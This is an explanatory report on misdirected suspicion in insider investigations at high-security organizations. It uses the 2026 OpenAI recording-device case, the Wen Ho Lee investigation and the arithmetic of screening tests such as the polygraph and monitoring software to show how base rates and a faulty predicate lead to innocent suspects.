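# False Accusations and Misdirected Suspicion in High-Security Research Organizations

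## What counts as a false accusation, and why AI labs are looking for insiders

Organizations that guard valuable secrets, such as intelligence agencies, nuclear weapons laboratories and, more recently, companies that build advanced AI systems, sometimes suspect the wrong person of betraying them. The suspect may lose their career and occasionally their freedom, while any real culprit may continue undetected as investigators look elsewhere. Missing a real spy is about as serious, since it can get people killed in an intelligence agency or give a competitor years of a company's work. A security office that acts on weaker evidence will catch more spies but also accuse more innocent people.

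In this report, an insider is someone with authorized access who uses it to harm the organization, for example by passing on its secrets. Security professionals often use the word for anyone with access. Vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access to sensitive work, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A mole hunt is a search inside an organization for an unidentified person working for an adversary, and it begins with a loss or the belief that there has been one.

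An inquiry's predicate is the set of facts that justify opening it, namely what the organization lost, when, and from where. A good predicate helps investigators and protects innocent people. Someone who was abroad on the day a file disappeared can offer that as an alibi only if investigators know which file disappeared and when.

Misdirected suspicion is investigative attention fixed on an innocent person or the wrong group, whether or not anyone openly accuses them. It can last for years without the person learning of it. A false accusation is a claim, put to the person or acted on, that they did something they did not do. Whether it is false depends on what happened, not on what anyone can prove. An accusation that fails in court may therefore still be true, and an investigator who makes a false one may honestly believe it.

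### Four errors

Sometimes a laboratory starts looking for a thief after a rival publishes a method it had thought secret, even though nothing leaked and the rival's researchers had worked out the method themselves.

Sometimes there was a leak, but someone other than the accused was responsible. In the late 1990s the FBI investigated CIA officer Brian Kelley for espionage committed by one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen.

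A suspect may also have done something less serious than what they are accused of. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, of giving China a warhead design. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling defence information.

An organization may also treat an honest whistleblower as a spy. For example, an employee might copy safety test results and send them to a regulator, a disclosure that the law may protect. Security staff who see only the copying might conclude that she is stealing the results for a competitor.

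The remedy depends on which error the organization has made. If nothing leaked, questioning more people will not help, and the investigators need to re-examine their basis for opening the case. If someone else did it, they need to widen the list of suspects quickly, because a real insider is still at work. If the suspect committed only a lesser offence, the error is harder to deal with, because the employer can point to real misconduct and feel vindicated, even though that misconduct does not support the original claim. If the suspect is a whistleblower, there may be no dispute about who copied what, and the question is who received the material and why.

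### From suspicion to finding

Several steps lie between a first doubt about a colleague and a verdict. Different people take them, on different standards of evidence.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Someone thinks a particular person could be responsible | Whether there was any loss, and whether this person had a part in it |
| Inquiry | Investigators believe they have enough facts to justify looking | Who did it; a sound predicate may point to nobody in particular |
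| Suspension | The employer thinks continued access is too risky for now | Whether the person did anything wrong |
| Charge | Prosecutors commit themselves to a specific claim and have some evidence for it | Whether the claim survives a defence, and anything the charge leaves out |
| Finding | A court has decided that specific claim after hearing both sides | Conduct outside the charge; after an acquittal, whether the person was in fact innocent |

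In American criminal law, a charge requires probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the offence. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. An employer may bring an internal charge on even weaker evidence.

Bail rulings, not-guilty pleas and firings are not steps on this ladder, though outsiders tend to read all three as verdicts. A judge ruling on bail mainly considers whether the defendant will come back to court and whether anyone is in danger in the meantime. A not-guilty plea requires the prosecution to prove its case and is not evidence either way. A firing records the employer's judgment, and in most of the United States an employer can fire someone without showing cause.

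### The OpenAI recording-device case

A current case shows how far apart the steps can be. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that on September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team sweeping an executive conference room in San Francisco for listening devices found one plugged into a USB port behind the television. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of a Justice Department press release, the company concluded that someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and installed it around September 28, and that its contents were encrypted. This is a strong predicate because it includes a physical object, a known room and a narrow range of dates. It did not yet include a loss, and Forlini reported that two weeks later neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything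 had leaked.

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the device and trace its origin, and that this led to a specific employee, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The employee was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked on the company's product team since July 2025. He denies the charge, no court has tried it, and the law presumes him innocent. That presumption determines who has to prove what, but it does not prevent anyone from weighing the evidence.

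According to Bot Mutiny's summary, prosecutors allege that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates although he had no authority to enter it. They say he went in on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. They also say he left a bag in another room that day, and that OpenAI's security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder in the bag. The FBI claims that between September 24 and 30 he used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building, installing and encrypting an audio recorder, and that he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. A second recorder found with his wallet would be hard to explain innocently. If the footage and the bag are what prosecutors say they are, they are much stronger evidence than the models' identification, which is only a lead.

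OpenAI suspended and dismissed Alfozan before any charge was public. The company told Forlini that between September 30 and October 9 it cut off his network access, restricted where he could go, put him on leave and took back his equipment, while agreeing on the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. He allegedly still got into the conference room on October 5, though it is unclear which restrictions were in force by then. The company fired him on October 9, and the FBI arrested him the same day.

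The charge is a single count of using, or endeavouring to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show whom the recordings were for or, since an attempt is enough, that the device captured anything useful. Officials' public statements went well beyond this charge. According to ABC News, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, alleged that Alfozan was trying to capture communications about the company's "super intelligence technology". The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also presented the arrest as a matter of national security. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) pointed out that the complaint does not allege spying. In an October 18 filing, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, and that more serious charges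 might follow.

The same prosecutors' office brought the larger charge in a 2019 case, when it accused two former Twitter employees and a third man of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by passing on information about Twitter's users (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). Prosecutors in that case set out to prove a foreign government's involvement, whereas in Alfozan's case a foreign government has so far come up mainly in arguments about whether he would flee.

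Prosecutors say that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. The day after his arrest, his wife and infant son left the country on a ticket that prosecutors say a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. His lawyers said that the couple had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. They also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month. They said the military official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left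 because of a visa problem, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

The date of the tickets is a fair point for the defence, since it makes it unlikely that he arranged the trip because someone had found the device. He could still have planned to record and then leave, and the point is weaker if he was already recording when he bought the tickets. Prosecutors now say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC. They say many include discussion of what may be trade secrets. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the little-known local site Focal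 News, adds that he allegedly kept AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. If the allegations are right, some recordings are older than the device behind the television, so he may have started recording before he bought the tickets, and prosecutors will have to explain how he made the earlier recordings.

On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. He was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay the whole bond, whatever its size, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6. His lawyers then sought his release again, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was treating an unfinished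 investigation as complete. On November 24, Tse granted release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

"There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at that hearing. Tse was deciding bail, and the remark was about what the government had charged and could support in November. Neither the remark nor the October ruling settled whether Alfozan was a spy. The day after the hearing, prosecutors moved to revoke his release, and a hearing on that request was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he is complying with every condition. Press coverage through December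 3 does not include a ruling. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

Of the four errors, the one to watch for here is the lesser offence. OpenAI's staff found a physical device, so the alarm had a basis, and no one has publicly suggested that Alfozan was a whistleblower. Whether prosecutors have the right man is for the jury to decide. A conviction on the present charge would establish only that he used a device to intercept conversations, or tried to, but many people would take it as proof that he spied for Saudi Arabia. Some of the coverage has already gone beyond the evidence. KQED captioned October 5 camera footage as showing Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had found the one behind the television five days earlier, and prosecutors say the footage shows him looking for it.

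### What AI labs hold, and who wants it

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Because copying leaves the original in place, a lab can lose its most valuable asset without noticing, or come to believe in a theft that never happened. This makes it harder to establish a sound factual basis for an investigation than when a document goes missing from a safe.

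Research methods are even harder to guard. An insider may be able to explain in a conversation what made a training run work or which approaches failed, and restricting file access won't prevent that. This is one reason a meeting room is worth bugging. According to the FBI's affidavit, OpenAI's executives used the room to discuss proprietary research and product plans and to brief government officials.

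Foreign companies and governments are among those who want such things, and the two are often hard to tell apart. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against an engineer, Linwei Ding, alleging that he had moved trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. The allegations against Alfozan likewise involve both a possible private career and possible service to a state. It is legal for a foreign investor to offer an AI engineer a job, and for the engineer to consider it. Many people in the field receive such offers, so an offer is weak evidence that someone is an insider unless there is also evidence that the person took something.

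## Why most people flagged by screening are innocent

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence, such as a job offer from abroad. It is the probability of the evidence if the person is guilty, divided by its probability if the person is innocent. If 60% of guilty insiders and 30% of innocent engineers had received a foreign offer, the offer would have a likelihood ratio of 2. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish guilt from innocence, and a ratio below 1 points towards innocence.

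The chance that a suspect is guilty also depends on the base rate, the share of real insiders among everyone an organization checks. Espionage is rare, so the base rate is very low, and a test that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. An innocent person the test flags is called a false positive, and a real insider it misses is called a false negative.

### A worked example

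Suppose an AI lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are malicious insiders, and gives everyone a test that catches 80% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. (The numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real base rate at any lab.) On average, the test flags 1.6 of the two insiders and about 250 of the 4,998 innocent people, so a flagged person has about a 0.6% chance of being guilty. The 5% is the share of innocent people who are flagged, but a manager might mistake it for the share of flagged people who are innocent and conclude that a flagged employee is 95% likely to be guilty.

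Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and it is easier to use when there are several pieces of evidence. In odds form it is:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds of guilt before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds that a given employee is an insider are 2 to 4,998, or 1 to 2,499. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 80% divided by 5%, which is 16. After a flag, the odds are therefore 16 to 2,499, or about 1 to 156, which is again a probability of about 0.6%. The flag makes guilt about 16 times as likely, but still very unlikely.

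In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculated how good a test must be for at least half of its flags to be right. Its likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the odds of innocence before the test, so a base rate of 1% requires a ratio of 99, and the imaginary lab would need 2,499. Pollanen studied the tools that American courts use to predict violent reoffending, which achieve ratios of roughly 2 to 6, and proved that recalibrating a tool's scores cannot raise the ratio because it doesn't change how people are ranked.

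A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the lab gives the people it flagged another test of the same quality. The odds rise by another factor of 16, to 256 to 2,499, and a person who fails both tests is guilty about 9% of the time. About a dozen innocent people are still flagged. The lab also misses some insiders, because each has only a 64% chance of failing both tests.

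The gain disappears if both tests react to the same trait. Suppose both actually detect nervousness, and 5% of innocent staff are nervous. The second test then flags the same 250 innocent people and the same insiders as the first, and the chance of guilt stays at 0.6%. Partial overlap also removes most of the gain. If the second test flags 90% of the insiders who failed the first and 60% of the innocent people who did, its likelihood ratio for that group is only 1.5, and the chance of guilt rises to just under 1%.

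Such overlap is likely in practice. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a scientific committee, notes that anxiety about being tested affects the same bodily responses as lying. Software that monitors behaviour has a similar weakness. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation study of insider detection, warns that apparently threatening behaviour may reflect illness, family circumstances, a change of role or neurodivergence. An employee with a child in hospital might log in at strange hours and be tense in an interview. A security office could easily count these as two separate grounds for suspicion, even though both have the same innocent cause.

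Failing the first test can also cause an innocent person to fail the second. The committee reports evidence that truthful people may respond to a polygraph as liars are expected to when others believe they are guilty. The polygraph is therefore not an independent test if the employee and the examiner both know that the software flagged him.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses them to infer whether the person is lying. In an investigation, the questions can be about a specific event, such as whether the person took a particular file home. In screening there is no such event, so the examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to anyone unauthorized, and an honest person may be unsure of the right answer.

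A National Research Council committee found 57 studies good enough to use in estimating polygraph accuracy. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four added anything resembling screening questions. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main American science funders expect. Across 52 laboratory datasets, the committee found a median accuracy index of 0.86. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents do much better than chance when the people tested haven't been trained to beat them. It thought that accuracy was almost certainly lower in the field than in the studies, and lower again for screening.

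The committee then worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the committee thought realistic. The agency has to choose how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails. A strict threshold fails people whose charts are even mildly suspicious, while a lenient one fails only those with the most suspicious charts. The first two rows below are the committee's figures, and the others are derived from them.

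| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 5 | 51 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.24 | 0.80 |

With the lenient threshold, almost all the innocent employees pass, and a fail becomes about ten times stronger as evidence of guilt. However, eight of the ten spies also pass and keep their access, so a pass lowers the odds of guilt by only a fifth. According to the National Research Council, programmes that fail very few people, as those at the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI reportedly did, must be missing most of the deceptive people they test.

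The committee called this an "unacceptable choice" for the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and said the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A cut of that size reduces false positives by about nine-tenths, but it makes a failed test more credible only if spies are more common in the remaining jobs.

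Later research has not changed these conclusions much. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), a review of the most common kind of polygraph test, concluded that the quality of the research had barely improved and that the 2003 findings still stood. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a newer experiment, reported more favourable results, with the polygraph correctly classifying 15 of 17 guilty and 15 of 17 innocent participants. That is a likelihood ratio of 7.5, so a flagged person in the 5,000-person lab would have a 0.3% chance of being guilty. With only 17 innocent participants, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to about a third. The examiner also set aside five examinations in which participants had tried to beat the test by methods such as deep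 breathing, which a real spy would have every reason to try. The type of test used in this experiment looks for concealed knowledge of a particular crime, so it cannot be used when nobody knows whether a crime has taken place.

Real screening programmes could in principle supply better data, but the people running them rarely find out who was lying. Some banks use polygraphs to screen applicants and staff in sensitive posts, including for disclosure of confidential information, and *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes software meant to check the examiners' work. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, a critique by other researchers, objects that a reviewer's disagreement with an examiner does not show that the examiner was wrong, because the reviewer has only another opinion. The objection seems right. If second opinions are the only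 check, a programme could run for decades without anyone learning its false positive rate.

An AI company could instead run interview transcripts through a language model. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 text-based lie-detection models and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with that accuracy on both lies and truths has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Large language models did no better than simpler methods, but those tested included Llama-2 and GPT-4.5, which are well behind current models, so the result may not hold for the newest ones. Only about one in eight of the reports used statements that could be verified as true or false, a problem that a better model would not fix.

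### Software that flags unusual computer use

Monitoring software has one clear advantage over the polygraph because it can look at what people did. The best published figures come from Google. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system the company has used since 2018. The system learns which documents, data tables and internal websites an employee is likely to open, given their role and the people they work with, and gives a high score to anything surprising. Opening a file is suspicious if neither the employee nor their colleagues have any apparent connection with the people who normally read it, but not merely because the file is rarely read.

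To test the system, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks playing malicious insiders and looking for sensitive material outside their own work. In one scenario, this material included unpublished AI research and model weights. Analysts would have caught three or four of the fifteen by auditing the ten highest-ranked people each day, out of a workforce of more than 100,000. The false positive rate would have been below 0.01% of the workforce per day. The calculation assumes that an analyst who audits an attacker always recognizes the attack, so the actual number caught might be lower.

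The rate is impressive, but it is a daily rate. If a lab with 5,000 staff flagged 0.01% of them every day, it would audit an innocent person about every two days, or about 180 times a year. The one-off test in the worked example had a false positive rate 500 times higher and flagged 250 innocent people. If the software had a 25% chance of catching each of the lab's two insiders over that year, about 0.3% of its flags would be right on average. Having an analyst read some logs is much easier on an innocent employee than failing a polygraph, and the employee may never hear of the audit.

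Kantchelian and colleagues also say that Facade cannot detect a rogue employee who opens sensitive files directly related to their own job, and that Google relies on other defences for this. This gap is serious at an AI lab, where the people best placed to steal model weights may be those who work with them every day.

Other systems have done worse or have been tested mostly on artificial data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people and a range of attacks on it, some by insiders. Software that matched events against known attack patterns found 73% of the attacks but also raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale used real login records from Los Alamos and allowed only ten false alarms a day, the study's methods found the simulated attackers just once. Adding a language model to sort the alerts removed 90% of the false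 alarms it was given, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks, which is still a better tradeoff than the polygraph offers.

In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) had ten language models search the records of a simulated company for three employees who were careless, disgruntled or malicious. Models with equal scores for their final verdicts differed greatly in how much harmless activity they flagged before reaching those verdicts. A company that compared products only on their verdict scores would miss this difference and could choose one that puts many more innocent employees under suspicion.

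Software with a much higher hit rate is usually looking for something common. In a deployment of *ADR* (2026), which monitors sessions with AI agents inside a company, analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false positives, 34% to be real problems, and 17% to be real but harmless, mostly the work of the company's own security testers. The most common real problem was an exposed password or other credential, which happens very often and is usually due to carelessness. Spies are much rarer, so a third of the alerts should not be expected to be right when the software is looking for them.

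Government vetting produces alerts on a far larger scale. According to Executive Gov, the US Department of Homeland Security's continuous vetting programme handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter and took an average of 13 days to review each one. The department classed 92% as low-risk and 2%, or about 10,000, as high-risk. Even a high-risk label is only a reason to look further and does not establish that the person did anything wrong.

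*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of honeypots (decoy files planted to attract insiders), finds that demanding more evidence before flagging anyone does not always protect innocent people. If the number of decoys and the length of monitoring stay fixed, requiring more suspicious acts reduces false detections but also lets more insiders through. If the employer then adjusts the decoys and the monitoring to catch as many insiders as before, the advantage for innocent staff can disappear.

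### What screening can still do

Defenders of screening can accept this arithmetic and still argue that screening is meant to do more than detect spies. It may also deter potential spies or prompt people to admit things, and a flag only needs to start an inquiry.

The best-known testimony that the risk of detection deters spies comes from Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he told interviewers that if he had expected a serious risk of detection, "I would never have done it." Hanssen had reason to blame the FBI's lax security, but his conduct gives the claim some support. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new mole hunt that he knew about.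 He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspectors doubted this.

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests, but the Bureau's leadership refused, largely out of concern about false positives. Given the figures above, that concern was well founded. It is harder to defend how little else the FBI did. In 25 years, Hanssen never filled in a financial disclosure form and had only one background reinvestigation, and the Bureau rarely checked how its staff used its case database.

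Hanssen himself said that financial disclosure, not the polygraph, would have deterred him most. He had deposited thousands of dollars of KGB cash in an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The inspectors also concluded that an audit of his database searches would have singled him out for investigation, because he had repeatedly looked up his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. An innocent agent might search for his own name out of curiosity but would have no reason to search for a spy's drop sites, so the likelihood ratio of those searches is very high.

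Polygraph examinations produce admissions, but this is a weaker argument for using them than it looks. The National Research Council accepted that people confess during these examinations, but found no evidence that they confess more readily than when attached to an inactive machine they believe is a polygraph. The effect depends on belief in the test, which the committee expected to fade as evidence of the test's weakness spread, and staff at an AI company can read that evidence themselves. The committee was even more worried that security officials would trust the test too much and relax other precautions for people who had passed it.

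Ames, the standard cautionary example, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed CIA polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. If the CIA used anything like the committee's lenient threshold, those passes were almost no evidence of innocence. Even a pass at the strict threshold only divides the odds of guilt by about four, and stronger evidence from elsewhere should easily outweigh it.

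The third reply, that a flag need only start an inquiry, is the best of them. The committee agreed that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee. Doctors use imperfect screening tests this way because they have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive, but the polygraph has no such follow-up test. An unexplained bank deposit or an odd database search is easier to deal with because investigators can check the explanation against records.

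An inquiry also has to be small enough to carry out. When the FBI lost two of its most important Soviet sources in the mid-1980s, a task force found that as many as 250 people in its Washington Field Office alone had probably known about them, about as many as the imaginary lab's first test flags. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the task force did not look for warning signs in any of them.

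The CIA's search was more manageable because only about forty of its employees had access to all the compromised sources. If exactly one of those forty was the mole, the odds against any one of them began at 39 to 1. A person flagged by a test with a likelihood ratio of 16 would then have had about a 29% chance of being guilty, compared with 0.6% in the 5,000-person lab. The available evidence was much stronger than such a test. Ames had deposited large sums of cash on the business day after several of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986. Those records existed by 1988, but investigators did not ask for them until the summer of 1992.

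A short list of suspects helps only if the culprit is on it. In the later search for the mole who turned out to be FBI agent Robert Hanssen, the FBI did not open a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000.

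## Starting from a wrong account of the leak: the Wen Ho Lee case

Investigators look for suspects among the people who could have passed on what leaked. If they are wrong about what leaked, they will look among the wrong people, however carefully they check each one. The best-documented example of such a faulty predicate is the case of Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist whom the FBI investigated for almost three years over secrets of an American warhead.

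Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, reviewed the case for the Justice Department in 2000. Two chapters of his review, *The Predicate* and *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, trace the error from its beginning. The government blacked out many names and technical findings in the released chapters, but the sequence of events is clear.

### What China had

By 1995 a series of Chinese nuclear tests had worried American weapons scientists by suggesting that China's warheads were improving fast. That summer a Chinese national gave the US government a document that seemed to explain why. Senator Arlen Specter (2000), in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, describes it as a 74-page Chinese plan from 1988 with dozens of facts about American warheads, mostly in a two-page chart. Some of the facts concerned the W-88, the newest American warhead,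 carried on submarine-launched missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed the source, but analysts still judged that the document contained real American secrets.

China's weapons had improved and China had some classified American data, but people disagreed about whether the data explained the improvement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) explains how this disagreement affected the search. Those who thought espionage had produced the new warheads would look for a wholesale transfer of the W-88 design, probably by one person at one laboratory, while anyone who thought China might have made the advance itself would look for the source of the particular facts in the document, which could have come from several people in different places.

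The Energy Department asked a group of weapons designers and intelligence analysts to assess the evidence, and in September 1995 they produced a two-page summary. According to Bellows, they agreed that the leaked information had helped China by showing what was achievable and which approaches would not work. They also concluded that China might have made its advances on its own.

Later assessments were similarly cautious about the size of the loss. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006) summarizes the intelligence agencies' damage assessment of April 1999. The agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its programme. They were unsure whether China had any blueprints, and thought published material and China's own work had also contributed. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken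 part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, argued that they had made important advances without spying.

The FBI never received the experts' two pages. On October 31, 1995, officials from the Energy Department's intelligence office briefed the Bureau instead, with no weapons designer present, and presented a stronger claim as the group's view. The FBI already had reason to question that claim. In August, its agent in Santa Fe had reported that people at the CIA and the Livermore weapons laboratory thought China could have done the work alone. In October he reported, at third hand, that the experts thought this was possible but not probable, and that they thought a leak could not be attributed to any one laboratory. Nobody at the FBI followed up either report.

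### Why a smaller leak meant more suspects

Relatively few people knew the whole design of the W-88, but many knew basic facts about it. The Navy used the warhead, contractors worked on it, and documents about it circulated among several laboratories and factories. The Energy Department exaggerated what China had obtained, and this made the list of possible sources too short.

The FBI's Albuquerque office estimated in late 1998 that about 250 people a year had had access to information on the W-88 warhead. A supervisor in the office thought there could easily be 300 suspects. By contrast, the Energy Department's investigators had found 70 Los Alamos employees who had travelled to China, and had narrowed these to 12 who they believed also had access to the W-88 information.

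As in the CIA's search among forty employees, a short list of suspects makes further evidence against any one of them more incriminating, but here the list was shorter than it should have been. If one of twelve equally likely suspects was responsible, evidence against one of them with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises that person's chance of guilt to 59%. With three hundred suspects, the same evidence raises it to only 5%. An investigator who starts with the short list can reason correctly about every piece of evidence and still be far too confident that the suspect is guilty.

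### A sieve that became a funnel

The Energy Department opened its own investigation, called an administrative inquiry, in September 1995. The FBI lent it an experienced agent but otherwise waited for the result. Bellows thought the FBI's deference inexplicable, because finding a spy required the FBI's expertise, even if assessing a warhead required the department's.

Over eight months, the inquiry's two investigators made four trips and interviewed three people other than the laboratories' counterintelligence staff. They kept the inquiry small to avoid alerting a spy, which meant not talking to most of the scientists who could have explained how widely the warhead data had spread. One Los Alamos scientist did tell them that many people had access during development, but no surviving draft of their report includes this remark.

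Lee was under suspicion before the inquiry began. His name is on a handwritten note from June 1995, along with several others. In July someone at Livermore linked him to the subject of an earlier FBI investigation, and by the end of October FBI agents were asking a colleague not to interview him because he might become the suspect. A Livermore scientist brought him up in December. In February someone at Los Alamos who saw the investigators' lists mentioned only Lee and his wife, Sylvia, from the names on them.

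Bellows traced Lee's prominence mainly to his connection with the earlier suspect and to the inquiry the FBI already had open on him. Neither showed that Lee had passed on anything about the W-88. Investigators may have seen mounting evidence when several people mentioned the same connection, but the repetition added no new evidence.

Meanwhile, the investigators left out places with equal access. They never visited Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, although their original plan included it. They did not review records at Sandia, the laboratory that turned the W-88 design into a usable weapon. They ruled out Livermore because a scientist there, who had misunderstood their question, gave them a date of March 1990, apparently too late for the laboratory to have been the source.

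Bellows wrote that the inquiry should have been a sieve, producing a number of suspects for the FBI to examine. Instead it became a funnel from which only the Lees emerged. He thought that the Energy Department should at least have:

1. repeated the experts' limited conclusions about what China had obtained
2. identified every location that had received that information
3. compiled records of foreign visitors and staff travel for the locations under its control.

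These steps are mostly clerical, and the third depends on the first two. Los Alamos travel records cannot show whether someone at Sandia was a better suspect.

### How editing strengthened the case

In early April 1996, the Energy Department's investigator wrote that it was premature to conclude that the Lees were responsible, because he had not examined all the data or done all the necessary interviews. But after the misunderstanding at Livermore, he called Lee the "most logical suspect".

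He then signed a report marked "pending". It listed the Lees and one other person as suspects and included a warning that investigators still had to review records at several other locations. The report still contained parts of the FBI agent's plan for the full investigation the agent expected to come next, although the investigator had cut most of the specific tasks.

The version that reached the FBI on May 28, 1996, was marked "closed" and unsigned. Someone in the Energy Department's intelligence office had removed the rest of the plan and the warning about other locations. This version described the third suspect as an anomaly unrelated to the inquiry, though nobody had investigated further. Investigators did not yet know that this person had never had the access they assumed, and Bellows concluded that the apparent purpose of the change was to make the case against the Lees look stronger.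 The FBI agent's name was still on the cover, but he had never seen this version and was surprised by it when Bellows's team interviewed him.

The report described Lee as the only person identified who had opportunity, motivation and legitimate access. Others also had access to the warhead and had travelled to China. Lee's supposed motive was to raise his standing with senior Chinese officials, but Bellows pointed out that anyone who gives a country secrets is likely to gain favour there. Because this motive would fit any suspect, its likelihood ratio is about 1.

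### Three years on one couple

Two days after receiving the report, the FBI opened a full investigation of only the Lees. It had several chances to correct the mistake. In September 1996, a weapons expert told the FBI that the leak would be very hard to locate because the Navy and contractors also had the plans. The agents filed the interview and continued their investigation.

In August 1997 Justice Department lawyers refused to ask a court to approve surveillance of Lee, partly because the FBI had not shown that he, rather than someone else on the list, had passed on the W-88 information. Bellows and the Senate committee both thought the lawyers had demanded too much proof for a surveillance order. But the lawyers had noticed a real gap in the FBI's case, and in December FBI headquarters told the Albuquerque office to open inquiries into other people named in the report. The office did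 not do so until March 1999.

A 1997 CIA review of China's weapons programme also contradicted what the Energy Department had told the FBI. Officials attached a summary of the FBI's investigation to the review, and that summary repeated the Energy Department's briefing. Bellows called this circular reasoning. A reader could easily have mistaken the summary for independent support of the Energy Department's claim.

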